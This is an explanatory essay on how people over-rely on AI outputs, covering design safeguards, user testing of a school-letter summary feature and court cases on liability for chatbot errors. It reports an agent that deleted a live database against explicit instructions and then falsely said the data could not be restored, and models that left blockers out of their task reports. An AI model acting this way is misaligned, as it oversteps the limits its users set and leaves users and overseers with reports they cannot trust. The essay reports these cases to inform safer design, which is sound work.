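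Checking assumptions did not make the work feel harder. Overall mental load was about the same in all four groups, and people found the assumptions question significantly less demanding than the two questions together. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that this is because an assumption is already present in a step of the plan, and the reader only has to compare it with the task. People answering a what-if question have to invent a change and trace its effects through the remaining steps. One of the 12 people the researchers interviewed separately had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start, but the assumptions question led this person to notice that the plan relied on information missing from the source material.

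The assumptions questions may also have helped simply because they gave people specific information about the plan, rather than because they asked about assumptions. GPT-4o wrote them for each step of each plan, with possible answers to choose from, while the what-if questions came from a fixed template. A team that copied the idea with a generic "What does this plan assume?" might get a smaller benefit.

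People's opinions did not match these results. They rated the two questions together as significantly more helpful than either one alone, although the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance. The paper's summary says people found the what-if question more helpful than the assumptions question, but the two ratings did not differ significantly. In the interviews, six people preferred the assumptions question and four preferred the what-if question.

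Some interviewees said the what-if question made them think more deeply, and one called it "more mental work than I expected". Perhaps people take effort as a sign that they are being careful. If so, a team that asks users which safeguard helps them most may choose the most tiring one. Asking users which answers they like carries a similar risk, because they may prefer the most flattering ones.

### Showing writers what they have borrowed

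A product can also point out people's reliance on AI without stopping them. In Welzel and Vincent (2026), *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, 47 people read a short story and wrote two pieces about it, one with an AI suggestion on screen and one without. Seeing a suggestion made their writing slightly more like it in wording, structure and sentiment. The effect came mainly from the task in which the AI supplied a full answer. People borrowed less in the other task, where it supplied only an outline, but the tasks also differed in other ways, so the outline may not fully explain this.

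Welzel and Vincent then built an editor with bars that show writers, as they type, how closely their text resembles the AI passages they have consulted. Four students tried it. One tried to lower the bars, and another decided after seeing them that there was room to rely on the AI more.

The editor may help a student who wants an essay to be their own work, but it measures similarity, not accuracy. If the date is wrong, a writer who rewords "the deadline is 12 May" as "everything is due by 12 May" will lower the bars without fixing the error. A marker beside each date or figure the writer has not yet checked would be more useful for catching errors.

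### When the output is a report of work done

Agents create a further problem, because the user often sees only the agent's account of what it did. Suppose a small company asks an agent to send payment reminders to 40 customers. The user can misread the agent's plan, its request for permission to use the company's email account, and its final message, "Task complete: reminders sent".

Approving a good plan doesn't tell the user whether the result is right. The plan describes what the agent is likely to do, but the agent may have the wrong list of customers or may not follow the steps. In the experiment with plans, the draft always matched the plan, but a real agent may depart from the plan when a step fails.

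A permission request shows what access the agent is requesting, but people may take it as a sign that the product has judged the action safe. The request may also cover more than it seems to. "Allow access to email?" could mean permission to send 40 reminders today, or to read and send anything from now on.

An agent's "Task complete" message may mean only that the agent has stopped working. An agent asked to send 40 reminders, for example, might have sent 37 and found no address for the other three customers. A language model writes the message and can leave out that failure, just as it can leave an allergy out of a summary.

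In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported this kind of omission. In two tests, the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file (OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026, has a section headed "Blocker Deception"). But the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, so an agent can behave better while working and still report less fully afterwards. OpenAI said that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. Two tests can't show how often the omissions occur in everyday work.

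Instructions are worth adding, but the model may not follow them. Ordinary software can report results more dependably. The email system records how many messages it sent, so the product can display "37 of 40 sent" regardless of what the agent writes. If a file was missing, the software that tried to open it can display the failure.

### Replit's deleted database

The best-known case of a misleading agent report involves Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software. In July 2025, the technology investor Jason Lemkin was using the agent to build an app and had told it to make no more changes without his permission. The agent deleted the app's live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but Replit's restore function worked when he tried it.

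Lemkin had good reason to expect the agent to obey his instruction, but it was only more text for the model to process. The agent could still delete the database without triggering an approval prompt. Its statement about restoring the data was also generated text, not the result of a test. Had Lemkin believed it, he might have given up on data he could recover in minutes.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode that let users plan with the agent without it changing anything. Separating the databases was the more important change, because it works even when the model doesn't follow an instruction and the user isn't watching. The case also shows the value of undo, which restored the data after the instruction failed.

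### Previews, approvals, change lists and undo

| | When it helps | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Preview** | Before the action | The finished email with its recipients | People skim long previews |
| **Approval prompt** | Before the action | "Delete 214 files?" | People approve frequent prompts unread |
| **Change list** | After the action | "3 prices changed", with old and new values | Somebody has to look at it |
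| **Undo** | After the action | Restoring yesterday's database | It can't recall what has left the system |

A preview is usually better than a bare approval prompt because it shows users what they are agreeing to. "Send email?" gives them nothing to check, but a preview with "To: all staff" at the top may stop an embarrassing mistake. The preview has to show the actual action, because a summary of the email by the model that drafted it could leave out a sentence the user needed to see.

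A list of changes works well for tasks with many small edits. If an agent updates a price list, the user can look through the old and new values much faster than they can reread the whole document. The list of changes should come from the software that made them, not from the agent's description.

Undo doesn't interrupt anyone, and it protects people who never read anything. But someone has to notice the mistake while undo still works. A company that keeps backups for a month can restore a deleted file next week, but it can't take back a wrong price that customers have already paid.

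Approval prompts are the most obvious safeguard and the easiest to overuse. Suppose an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 500 is harmful. The user sees a harmful request about once every ten working days, after hundreds of harmless ones. If each request takes 20 seconds to read, reading them all takes nearly 17 minutes a day, or about two hours and 45 minutes for every harmful request.

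Users save time by approving every prompt unread if the damage would take ten minutes to repair. Reading the prompt is well worth the time when an action would destroy the company's records, but users can't know which kind of request is coming, and the prompts all look alike. Parasuraman and Riley described this false-alarm problem, and telling people to pay more attention won't solve it. The product's log also becomes a misleading record of consent, since it shows that a person approved the harmful action.

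A better solution is to ask less often. Suppose 45 of the 50 daily requests are for harmless actions, such as reading a file or editing a copy the user can restore. If the product allows those without asking, the user sees five requests a day. One in 50 is now harmful, and finding it takes about 17 minutes of reading over ten days. The remaining requests should also look different from routine messages and state the consequence, as in "This deletes the live database. The last backup is from Tuesday."

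### A rule for placing the stop

A stop is worth adding when the harm it prevents is greater than the time and useful work it costs. For a single output, a team can estimate the harm prevented as:

chance of an error × share of errors the check would catch × cost of an error that gets through

Reversibility affects the last term, because an error the user can undo in a minute does little harm. Ease of checking affects both the middle term and the time the check takes. The figures below are invented. Most teams will have only rough estimates, but even those show where a stop would be wasted.

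Suppose one AI-generated email draft in 100 contains a mistake that takes ten minutes to fix, and a compulsory check would catch half of these mistakes. The check would save an average of three seconds per draft (0.01 × 0.5 × 600 seconds), so it isn't worth having if it takes 20 seconds. Instead, the product should show the draft and hold each message briefly after the user clicks "Send", so that they can cancel it. A compulsory check makes sense for unusual emails, such as one that goes to 500 people or sends a salary file outside the company.

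Suppose an agent prepares payments from invoices, and one payment in 1,000 would go to the wrong account and not be recovered. A person who compares the account with the invoice would catch 80 percent of these errors. For a £2,000 payment, this check prevents an average loss of £1.60 (0.001 × 0.8 × £2,000). If the check takes 15 seconds of an employee's time at £24 an hour, it costs 10 pence.

The check is clearly worthwhile here, but below about £125 it would cost more than it saves. The company could let the agent make small payments to known suppliers and stop for large payments and any new account. When the agent stops, the screen should show the payee, amount and account number next to the same details on the invoice. The employee could also type in the invoice amount before seeing the agent's figure, which is a version of the "own answer first" design that takes only seconds.

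An error in a medical summary can do serious harm, and nobody can take back a drug that a patient has swallowed. But a compulsory box marked "I have reviewed this summary" would do almost nothing to help readers catch a missing allergy, because nothing on the page looks wrong. The check would therefore prevent little harm, however serious the error.

When an AI summary of a patient's record leaves out allergies, the product has to make the omission visible before it asks anyone to check. It could take the allergy list directly from the record, without passing it through the model, and distinguish "no known allergies" from "nobody has recorded an answer". The product should interrupt people when they prescribe a drug, not when they open the summary to book an appointment. The message could state the assumption the prescriber is about to rely on, such as "No allergies on record. Staff last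 asked in 2019." The prescriber can then ask the patient, or look for another source if the patient can't answer.

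## How can a team design and test for the way people will use a feature?

Besides deciding where to make people stop, a team has to decide what the feature should attempt, find out whether people catch its errors, and keep checking after release.

Suppose a company makes an app that schools use to send letters to parents, and wants to show a short AI summary above each letter. A two-page letter about a museum trip contains these sentences: "Year 4 will visit the science museum on Thursday 14 May. Please send a packed lunch. We need the signed consent form by Monday 11 May. Children without a form will stay at school." The summary reads "Year 4 visits the science museum on Thursday 14 May. Send a packed lunch." The summary is accurate but omits the consent form, so a parent who relies on it may not return the form, in which case the child will miss the trip.

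### Step one: list the readers and what they will do next

The team starts by listing who will read the summary, including people who don't use the app. A father reads it on a crowded bus. A mother who is learning English depends on it because the full letter takes her ten minutes to read. A grandmother who looks after the child gets it as a screenshot and can't open the letter. All three see the school's name at the top and will probably assume someone at the school wrote the summary.

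The team then writes down what each person will do next. The father packs a bag, the mother copies the date into her calendar and deletes the letter, and the grandmother buys bread for sandwiches. None of these actions would reveal that a form is missing.

The list should also include foreseeable misuse. After a few weeks of good summaries, many parents will stop opening the letters. Some will use a summary of the school's illness policy to decide whether a child who was sick last night can go to school. Separated parents may quote a summary in an argument about what the school told them.

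Microsoft suggests imagining the news headline that would appear if people relied too much on the product. For the school app, it might be "Pupils miss trip after school app omits deadline". *Errors + graceful failure*, a worksheet from Google's PAIR research team, sets aside about an hour for leads from different departments to collect examples of errors. The company should also invite a school secretary, because she knows which letters parents already misunderstand.

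Google PAIR's chapter *Errors + Graceful Failure* rates the risk of error as higher when people are new to a task, short of time or multitasking, and the stakes as higher when health, safety or money is involved. It also describes *context errors*, in which the software works as designed but makes a wrong assumption about the user. For example, a parent with children in Years 2 and 4 might see "No homework this week" and not know which child the message is about.

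### Step two: decide what the feature should not do

The team can now narrow the feature. Letters about medicines, allergies, illness, child protection and school closures could appear in full with no summary. The secretary could choose the category from a menu when she sends the letter, so this safeguard doesn't depend on the model. Letters that take only a few seconds to read don't need a summary either.

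For the remaining letters, the team could replace the paragraph with four fixed fields: date, what to bring, what to return, and cost. Each field would quote a sentence from the school's letter. Quoting stops the model from changing the sentence's meaning, though it may still pick the wrong sentence. Fixed fields also make some omissions visible, because a parent may wonder about a "Return by" field with no date. That field should read "No deadline found" rather than "No deadline", because the software may have missed one.

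The team had also planned a chat box where parents could ask anything about a letter. Parents would ask whether a child with chickenpox can come on the trip, so the team replaces the chat box with a button that sends the question to the school office. Google PAIR points out that someone who takes over from an AI system needs to know the situation, what to do next and how to do it. The button should therefore attach the letter, and the school has to make sure somebody replies before Thursday.

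The app should ask the secretary for missing facts before the letter goes out. If the letter mentions "Friday" without a date, she can add one. She can also approve the four fields, and her one check covers the hundreds of families who get the same letter. She may skim, but she knows why the school is sending the letter and is more likely than a parent to notice that the form is missing.

The secretary could also fill in the four fields herself, without AI. If that takes two minutes per letter and the school sends ten letters a week, the AI can save her at most 20 minutes a week. The team should compare its feature with this simple form as well as with a two-page letter, and be willing not to release the feature.

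### What published guidelines recommend

Large technology companies have published advice on these decisions. Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condenses 168 recommendations into 18 guidelines. IBM's *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (Weisz, He and colleagues, 2024) sets out six principles with four strategies each. Google's advice is in the *People + AI Guidebook* (Google PAIR, 2019).

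| | Advice on scope | Basis for the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Amershi and colleagues | When unsure what the user wants, ask or do less | 49 practitioners looked for the guidelines in 20 products |
| Google PAIR | Return control to the user when the AI fails | Contributions from over 100 Google staff and outside experts, and academic research |
| Weisz and colleagues | Decide whether to expose or restrict abilities beyond the intended use | 18 practitioners reviewed nine products, and two product teams applied the principles |
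| Microsoft's overreliance framework | Assess the harm in each use, then help people notice and check errors | Reviews of research on overreliance |

All four tell teams to be open about what a system can't do. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust* gives the most useful example, a running app that warns after 6 p.m. that its routes don't account for street lighting. That warning is better than "Be careful on your evening run" because it gives people the information they need to judge for themselves. The school app could say "This summary doesn't cover the attached timetable".

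The same chapter suggests building early trust in a new product by using sources that people already trust. In its example, the running app lists routes that the local council has published, which is reasonable because the council chose them. Putting a school's name above text that nobody at the school has read would also build trust, but people would have no good reason for it. The chapter also advises companies to launch only if the product meets the standard they have described to users.

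Google has revised its guidebook since the 2021 edition, and its 2024 developer conference session *People-centered AI* presented advice from a recent update. Design Principles FTW's *Principles for AI design by PAIR* (2025) lists five newer principles, including one to align products with how people behave in real situations. It warns that people may use a growing product for unexpected tasks, and that their interactions can differ from the data developers use for testing.

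These guidelines have less experimental support than you might expect from how many there are. *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (2020) found that, of Microsoft, Google and Apple, only Microsoft had explained how it developed and evaluated its guidelines. In Microsoft's evaluation, practitioners judged whether the guidelines were clear and relevant, which doesn't show that following them prevents mistakes.

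*Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys* (Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, 2023) came closer to an experiment. Its 1,300 participants read descriptions of fictional office products that either followed or violated a guideline. Sixteen of the 18 surveys worked as intended, and in the other two the difference between the products wasn't noticeable enough. In those 16, people generally saw the products that followed a guideline as more useful, according to *Measuring User Experience Inclusivity in Human-AI Interaction via Five User Problem-Solving Styles* (2021). But participants didn't have to catch any errors, and people can also prefer a flattering answer that misleads them.

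There is even less evidence on scope. Amershi and colleagues originally had a separate guideline about handing over to a person. They merged it into the one about doing less when unsure, partly because their colleagues had found few examples of it in 13 products. That shows the practice was rare, but not that it doesn't help. The 18 practitioners at IBM did not assess the advice on restricting extra abilities, because outsiders can't see how a company made such decisions. The case for narrow scope therefore rests mainly on reasoning. Leaving out a summary feature prevents its summaries from misleading people, but also removes any help they would have given.

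In earlier experiments on helping people check outputs, the strongest results came from links to good sources, colour on doubtful numbers and steps that made people think first. Passi and colleagues describe another method that suits the school app. A model wrote critiques of its own summaries, and people who used them found 50 percent more mistakes. The app could add a line such as "Not included above: a form to return". Parents might take the absence of such a line to mean that nothing is missing, so the team would need to test it.

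None of these remedies is safe to copy without testing. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found that interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six.

### Step three: test with real people and known errors

The test should resemble a school morning. The company recruits parents, including some who are still learning English, and gives them a phone with letters from an invented school, so that a mistake doesn't make a child miss a real trip. The parents then have a limited time to plan the week. Asking them "Is this summary correct?" would be a poor test because it prompts them to look for errors, which the father on the bus wouldn't do.

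The team checks every summary beforehand and puts errors in some, so it knows which ones are wrong. The errors should be kinds the model really makes, such as a missing deadline or the wrong year group. A parent who plans to send a lunch but no form has over-relied on the museum summary. A parent who disregards a correct summary and calls the office to ask whether there is really no form has under-relied. Opening the letter to check is neither, but it takes time, so the team records it separately.

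Another group plans the week from the letters alone, for comparison, because busy parents also miss deadlines in long letters. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend judging whether people reached their goal, which here is getting the child on the bus to the museum.

### How many summaries to test

Suppose the team wants to know how often parents accept wrong summaries, to within 10 percentage points either way. The usual formula for the number of wrong summaries it needs is:

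*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *m*²

Here *p* is the expected rate and *m* is the margin of error. The 1.96 gives 95 percent confidence, meaning that about 95 in 100 such tests would produce a range that includes the true rate. The required sample is largest when the expected rate is near 50 percent. With *p* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.1, the required sample is about 96.

If the model gets one summary in ten wrong, parents would have to read about 960 ordinary summaries to see 96 wrong ones. If the team *seeds* errors (adds them deliberately) so that half the summaries are wrong, parents would need to read only 192. The team can then use the 96 wrong summaries to measure overreliance and the 96 right ones to measure underreliance.

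This calculation assumes that each judgment is independent, but judgments by the same person rarely are. Yazan and colleagues found that checking was mostly a habit, so a parent who misses one error will probably miss others. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*, where *k* is the number of wrong summaries each person sees and *r* is the correlation between results from the same person. If each parent sees six wrong summaries and the correlation is 0.2, the sample doubles from 96 wrong summaries read by 16 parents to 192 read by 32.

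Seeding can also change the behaviour the team wants to measure. Parents who notice that half the summaries are wrong may start opening every letter, so the test would make overreliance look too low and underreliance too high. The size of this effect is hard to predict, since more failures lowered people's bids only a little in the diagram experiment. Telling parents in advance to expect errors works as a warning, so the consent form should say only that some material may be inaccurate, and the team should explain the errors afterwards.

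A more realistic design gives 96 parents ten summaries each, nine right and one wrong, with the wrong one near the end. This again takes 960 readings, but every parent can see the same letters, so the team has far fewer summaries to prepare and check. Each parent also sees only one error, which avoids repeated wrong answers from the same person.

### Reading the results

Suppose the company tests two versions this way, each with its own 96 parents. These results are invented.

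| | Paragraph | Four fields with quotes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong summaries accepted (overreliance) | 48 of 96 (50%) | 29 of 96 (30%) |
| Right summaries rejected (underreliance) | 43 of 864 (5%) | 130 of 864 (15%) |
| All mistakes | 91 of 960 (9%) | 159 of 960 (17%) |

Compared with the paragraph, the fields prevented parents from accepting a wrong summary 19 times but led them to reject a correct one 87 more times. The fields are therefore the better choice if acting on a wrong summary does at least five times as much harm as disregarding a right one. A missed trip is easily that much worse than a needless call to the office, but a forgotten cake sale may not be. A single accuracy score would ignore this difference in harm and rank the paragraph higher, because parents made fewer mistakes with it.

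These estimates are rough. The fields reduced overreliance by 20 points in the test, but the true difference could plausibly be from 6 to 33 points. Choosing between two versions with closer results would require testing many more parents.

### Why simulated users are a weak substitute

Companies increasingly use language models to simulate users because this costs less than recruiting people. Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients did not reproduce the difficulties real participants had, and two later studies found similar gaps between simulated and real users in customer service.

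For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users of the same AI agent. The best simulator scored 76.0 on a 100-point scale of resemblance to human behaviour and ratings, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

The simulated customers were too cooperative. They tended to give all their details at once, showed little uncertainty and adjusted without objecting when the agent made a mistake, whereas people were more likely to object. This made the agent look more successful than it was with people, and the simulators also gave it higher ratings. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating users, except among OpenAI's GPT models, so a team can't assume that a newer simulator solves the problem.

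Simulated users may also misrepresent some people more than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated users underestimated an agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulations represented speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English least well. A school app could have the same problem, because many of the parents it serves don't write the way a language model does.

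Neither study tested people reading summaries, and simulation is probably even less suited to that, because a simulated parent receives the whole text and is not in a hurry. Language models are still useful for writing hundreds of awkward test letters, such as ones with two trips in one paragraph or a date that changes halfway through. The team can fix the errors these letters expose before it asks parents to spend an hour on the test.

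### Step four: keep checking after release

After release, the team can no longer be sure which summaries are wrong. Google PAIR uses the term *background errors* for failures that neither the user nor the system notices. User feedback is unlikely to reveal these errors, so the team needs a separate quality check to find them.

For the school app, this means a weekly audit of randomly chosen letters. The auditor should read each letter and write down what a parent needs to know before looking at the summary. Someone who reads the summary first may overlook what it leaves out.

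A feature may still make serious errors even if an audit finds none. If an auditor finds no serious errors in *n* summaries, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*, by the rule of three. Finding none in 600 summaries therefore suggests a rate below 1 in 200. At that rate, an app that sends 40,000 summaries a week could still send up to 200 with serious errors.

The team should also record how often secretaries correct the fields before sending a letter, since they know what it should say. Google PAIR lists other ways to hear from users, including customer service, social media, surveys and diary studies. But the first person to notice a problem may not use the summaries. A teacher might find six children at the school gate without forms, just as the BBC found false headlines under its name on other people's phones. The company needs a contact address that people can use without an account,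 and someone with the authority to act on the reports.

### When to withdraw a feature, and whom to tell

The team should decide before release what would make it switch the summaries off, because after release people will have reasons to wait for more data. It could, for example, pause them in any week when an audit of 600 summaries finds three or more serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is 1 in 1,000, chance alone would trigger a pause in about 2 percent of weeks, or roughly once a year. If the rate is 1 in 100, a pause would follow in about 94 percent of weeks.

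The team should act on some errors the first time they occur. If the app summarizes a letter about an allergy despite the exclusion, the team should stop all summaries from that route until it knows why. Pausing is easy if the app can return to showing the full letter, so the team should build and test that switch before launch.

Withdrawal doesn't help parents who have already read the wrong summary. The company should keep a record of what each family saw, and send every affected family a correction as soon as it confirms a serious error. The correction should say what was wrong and what to do, such as "Our summary of Tuesday's letter left out the consent form. Please return it by Monday." A general notice like "We have improved our summaries" would be useless to the father on the bus. The school should get the correction too, because it can reach the grandmother and may be able to extend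 the deadline.

### What this work costs

If each audit takes two minutes, checking 600 summaries a week takes 20 hours, or about half of a full-time job. That averages less than two seconds per summary across 40,000 summaries. A small company may not be able to afford the audits, but it could require secretaries to approve every summary, or it could offer only the form without AI.

A cautious team also withholds useful answers, and that loss is harder to see. Suppose 2,000 of the weekly summaries would be of letters about health, and 1 in 100 of those summaries would contain a serious error. Excluding them prevents 20 bad summaries and withholds 1,980 good ones. If more than about 1 percent of parents would miss something serious in the full letter but not in a good summary, the exclusion could do more harm than it prevents. The mother who is learning English is the most likely to lose out.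 The team can check for this harm in the comparison group that reads only the letters, and should drop an exclusion that makes people worse off.

The right limits depend on the task. A design lead at Atlassian recommends allowing a lot of variation when people want ideas, very little when they want specific facts, and almost none when the system checks compliance with rules. If the school app also helped parents think of costumes for World Book Day, that feature would need hardly any of these precautions.

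### Would better models make this unnecessary?

Models are improving quickly, so a company might reasonably question spending months on errors that next year's model won't make. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that measuring overreliance becomes more essential as systems become more capable, because errors become harder to detect. People may indeed catch a smaller share of the errors, but the total harm can still fall. If the error rate drops from 10 percent to 1 percent while the share of errors that parents accept rises from 50 to 90 percent, accepted errors fall from 50 to 9 per 1,000 summaries.

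A better model is therefore a good reason to repeat the test and perhaps relax some of the limits. It also increases the need for seeded errors, because at a 1 percent error rate parents would have to read about 9,600 ordinary summaries to see 96 wrong ones.

Weisz and colleagues distinguish flaws in an output from mismatches between what a person wants, what they ask for and what the model produces. They argue that better technology might remove the flaws, but the mismatches would persist. Even a flawless summary for parents may leave out the pick-up time that the grandmother needs. And if the secretary types the wrong date, the summary will repeat it to every family.

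## Who is responsible when someone relies on a wrong output?

Suppose a school app's AI summary of a letter leaves out the consent form, and a child misses a museum trip. The company can argue that everyone knows AI makes mistakes and that the full letter was one tap away. The parent can reply that the company put the summary at the top of the screen so that people wouldn't have to open the letter.

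Users often know better than the company how much depends on an answer. A company that had to guarantee every generated sentence might also withdraw features that help far more people than they mislead. But the company chooses the model, the wording and the placement, and the user usually can't tell which answers are wrong.

Responsibility also depends on who can check the output most easily. A school secretary can check a summary once on behalf of every family. But when a lawyer asks a general chatbot for precedents, only the lawyer knows what the filing has to prove, and courts have fined lawyers who filed invented cases.

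Judges decide between these arguments by applying laws on defamation, advertising, trademarks or negligence, each of which protects different people. In several of the cases so far, the person who sued was the subject of the output and had not relied on it.

### Google's scam warning about two publishers

In January 2026, when people typed the name of a Munich publisher's online shop into Google, it suggested adding the German word for "scam". If they accepted, an AI Overview answered "Yes", listed the features of the supposed scam and gave advice on what to do. It said the publisher and its subsidiary GeraMond, which sells books and magazines on technology and history, lured customers into subscription traps, demanded money from people who had already paid and kept changing names to avoid identification. A second version described bills for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that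 had never happened.

The software had mixed the publishers up with other companies. The first source it linked to was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers.

The publishers complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

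On 28 May 2026, the Munich regional court ordered Google to stop making most of these claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26). The order is an interim injunction, which a court can grant quickly if the evidence makes the applicant's case credible, even without full proof. The publishers did not ask for compensation in these proceedings.

### Why the links did not protect Google

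German courts normally hold a search engine responsible for other people's pages only after someone has pointed out an obvious violation. They reason that the web would be unusable without search engines, which can't investigate every page they list. Google argued that its AI overviews deserved the same protection.

The court disagreed because the overview used its own words and structure, gave its own advice, and linked the publishers to companies that none of the cited pages connected them with. People can also find those pages through ordinary search results, so they don't need an overview to use the web. Google can check its text against the source pages without contacting anyone. The court also worried that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue, since the websites had never made the false claims.

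Google also argued that readers could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that readers might be able to check, but held that this doesn't excuse whoever made the statement. It compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, where a false headline that makes sense on its own can make the newspaper liable even if the article inside gives the full story. The overview likewise gave a complete answer with no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had little reason to investigate.

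The court added that the overview would be much less useful if everyone treated it as unreliable and had to read all the links anyway. This is the best answer to Google's argument, because a company that offers a feature to save people reading can't reasonably defend the feature's errors by saying they should have read the links. In practice, people rarely open them.

The court's statement that nothing hinted at unreliability is easier to dispute, because the text carried an AI label and a menu with further explanation. Another court might give that label more weight, but labels did little to protect readers in the experiments on flattery and false memories.

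The publishers lost on two points. They had not shown that a claim that they worked with a certain debt collector was false. The court also refused to ban a sentence saying that they sold subscriptions dishonestly, because it appeared in neither overview and was at most a conclusion that readers might draw. Under German law, an unstated claim counts only if it is factual and readers cannot avoid inferring it from the text. Google is therefore not responsible for every misreading of an overview, and an accurate summary that leads some people to a wrong conclusion would be harder to challenge on these grounds.

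Google said the German case concerned "specific and narrow errors" (Reuters, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, 2026). In June, when the ruling was not yet final, Connor reported in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026) that Google would appeal. No appeal decision had appeared by early December.

### A different result in Berlin

Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026) rejected a perfume company's trademark infringement claim over Google's AI answers, which had named cheaper imitations of the company's perfumes and linked to the sellers. The court held that an ordinary user recognises the text as a new format for search results and doesn't expect Google to write content of its own.

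SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) argues that the two rulings don't necessarily conflict. The perfume answers largely repeated what the search results contained, with links for each statement, whereas the Munich overview included a fabricated connection and advice on how to respond. The legal tests also differed. The trademark test was whether Google had used the brands to promote its own business, and Google can be responsible for the text in other ways without having done that.

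The Munich and Berlin courts disagreed about who controls the output. The Munich court said only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms. The Berlin court said the content depended on what other people had published and that Google did not steer it. The Berlin court's description fits an accurate summary reasonably well, but not a false claim that appears on none of the source pages.

The law firm Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach. Its *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) warns that if every generated answer counted as the company's own statement, companies might suppress too much. The concern is fair, since an overview about a real scam can protect people. Google went further in Munich, arguing that liability would make AI search impossible, but the court found that Google had offered no evidence.

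Grünecker also suggests that the Munich court's view of complaints may matter more to search companies than the question of authorship. The judges said it might be reasonable to require a check only after someone complains, but the company would then have to compare the disputed text with its sources, even if the error wasn't obvious. This seems a modest demand, and the comparison would have quickly exposed the mistake about the publishers, because the first linked article was about somebody else.

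### A clinic's invented specialists

A company can less easily blame other people's web pages when its chatbot is describing the company's own staff. The chatbot of Aesthetify, a German beauty treatment company, told people that the company's two managing directors, known as "Dr Rick" and "Dr Nick", were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Both are doctors, but neither has a specialist qualification.

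After a complaint, Aesthetify switched the chatbot off, adjusted it and switched it back on, according to the law firm Härting. The company admitted that the answers were wrong but refused to give a binding promise not to repeat them, so the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued.

Aesthetify said its AI chatbot worked largely on its own. On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held that the chatbot's answers were still the company's own conduct under unfair competition law. The company could give the chatbot instructions and filter its answers by keyword, and the court did not accept that software was a "third party". After the chatbot was repaired, it answered questions about specialist titles neutrally, which supports the court's reasoning.

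Härting points out that companies face a risk because nobody can foresee every answer a chatbot will give. But Aesthetify could have predicted that patients would ask about its doctors' qualifications. It could have answered those questions from a fixed list.

The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the judgment as not final as of June.

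In September 2025, the regional court in Hamburg, Germany, had ruled against the operator of a chatbot that invented a claim about an organisation. The same month, the Frankfurt regional court accepted that a false AI Overview could in principle break competition law, but rejected the case before it. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* describes the Munich, Hamm, Hamburg and Frankfurt decisions as "convergence". That is too strong, because the paper leaves out Berlin and only three of its four courts ruled against a company.

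### Air Canada's refund promise

The best-known case about a customer who relied on a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused the refund because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

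The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, and Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have read it. The tribunal replied that customers had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. It also rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It found the airline "responsible for all the information on its website", as quoted by GZERO Media. The airline had to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

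This was a small claim, and the decision doesn't bind other courts, but lawyers elsewhere cite it. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the Hamm judgment as consistent with it and reports early signs that judges will treat chatbots' statements like any other text on a website. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, use the case to discuss how a similar dispute might go in South Africa.

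### When warnings helped the company

OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI* in a Georgia state court in May 2025. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had given ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit and asked for a summary. ChatGPT first responded that it couldn't open the link, then produced a summary in which the lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters, who had no connection to the real case, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group.

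Riehl had used ChatGPT before, knew that it sometimes invented things, and had seen OpenAI's warnings. He also had a copy of the real complaint. Within about an hour and a half he had established that the accusation was false, and he never published it. The court concluded that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the answer as fact.

The court also gave two other reasons, either of which would have been enough for OpenAI to win. Walters had not shown the degree of fault by the company that American defamation law requires, and he could not recover damages because he had suffered no actual loss and had never asked for a correction. The case therefore doesn't establish that a warning protects a company when a reader believes the accusation and passes it on.

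A Chinese court also gave weight to warnings. In June 2025, a man named Liang asked a chatbot about a university, and it invented a campus, according to Sixth Tone. When he showed that the campus did not exist, the chatbot offered to compensate him if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued for nearly 10,000 yuan and lost.

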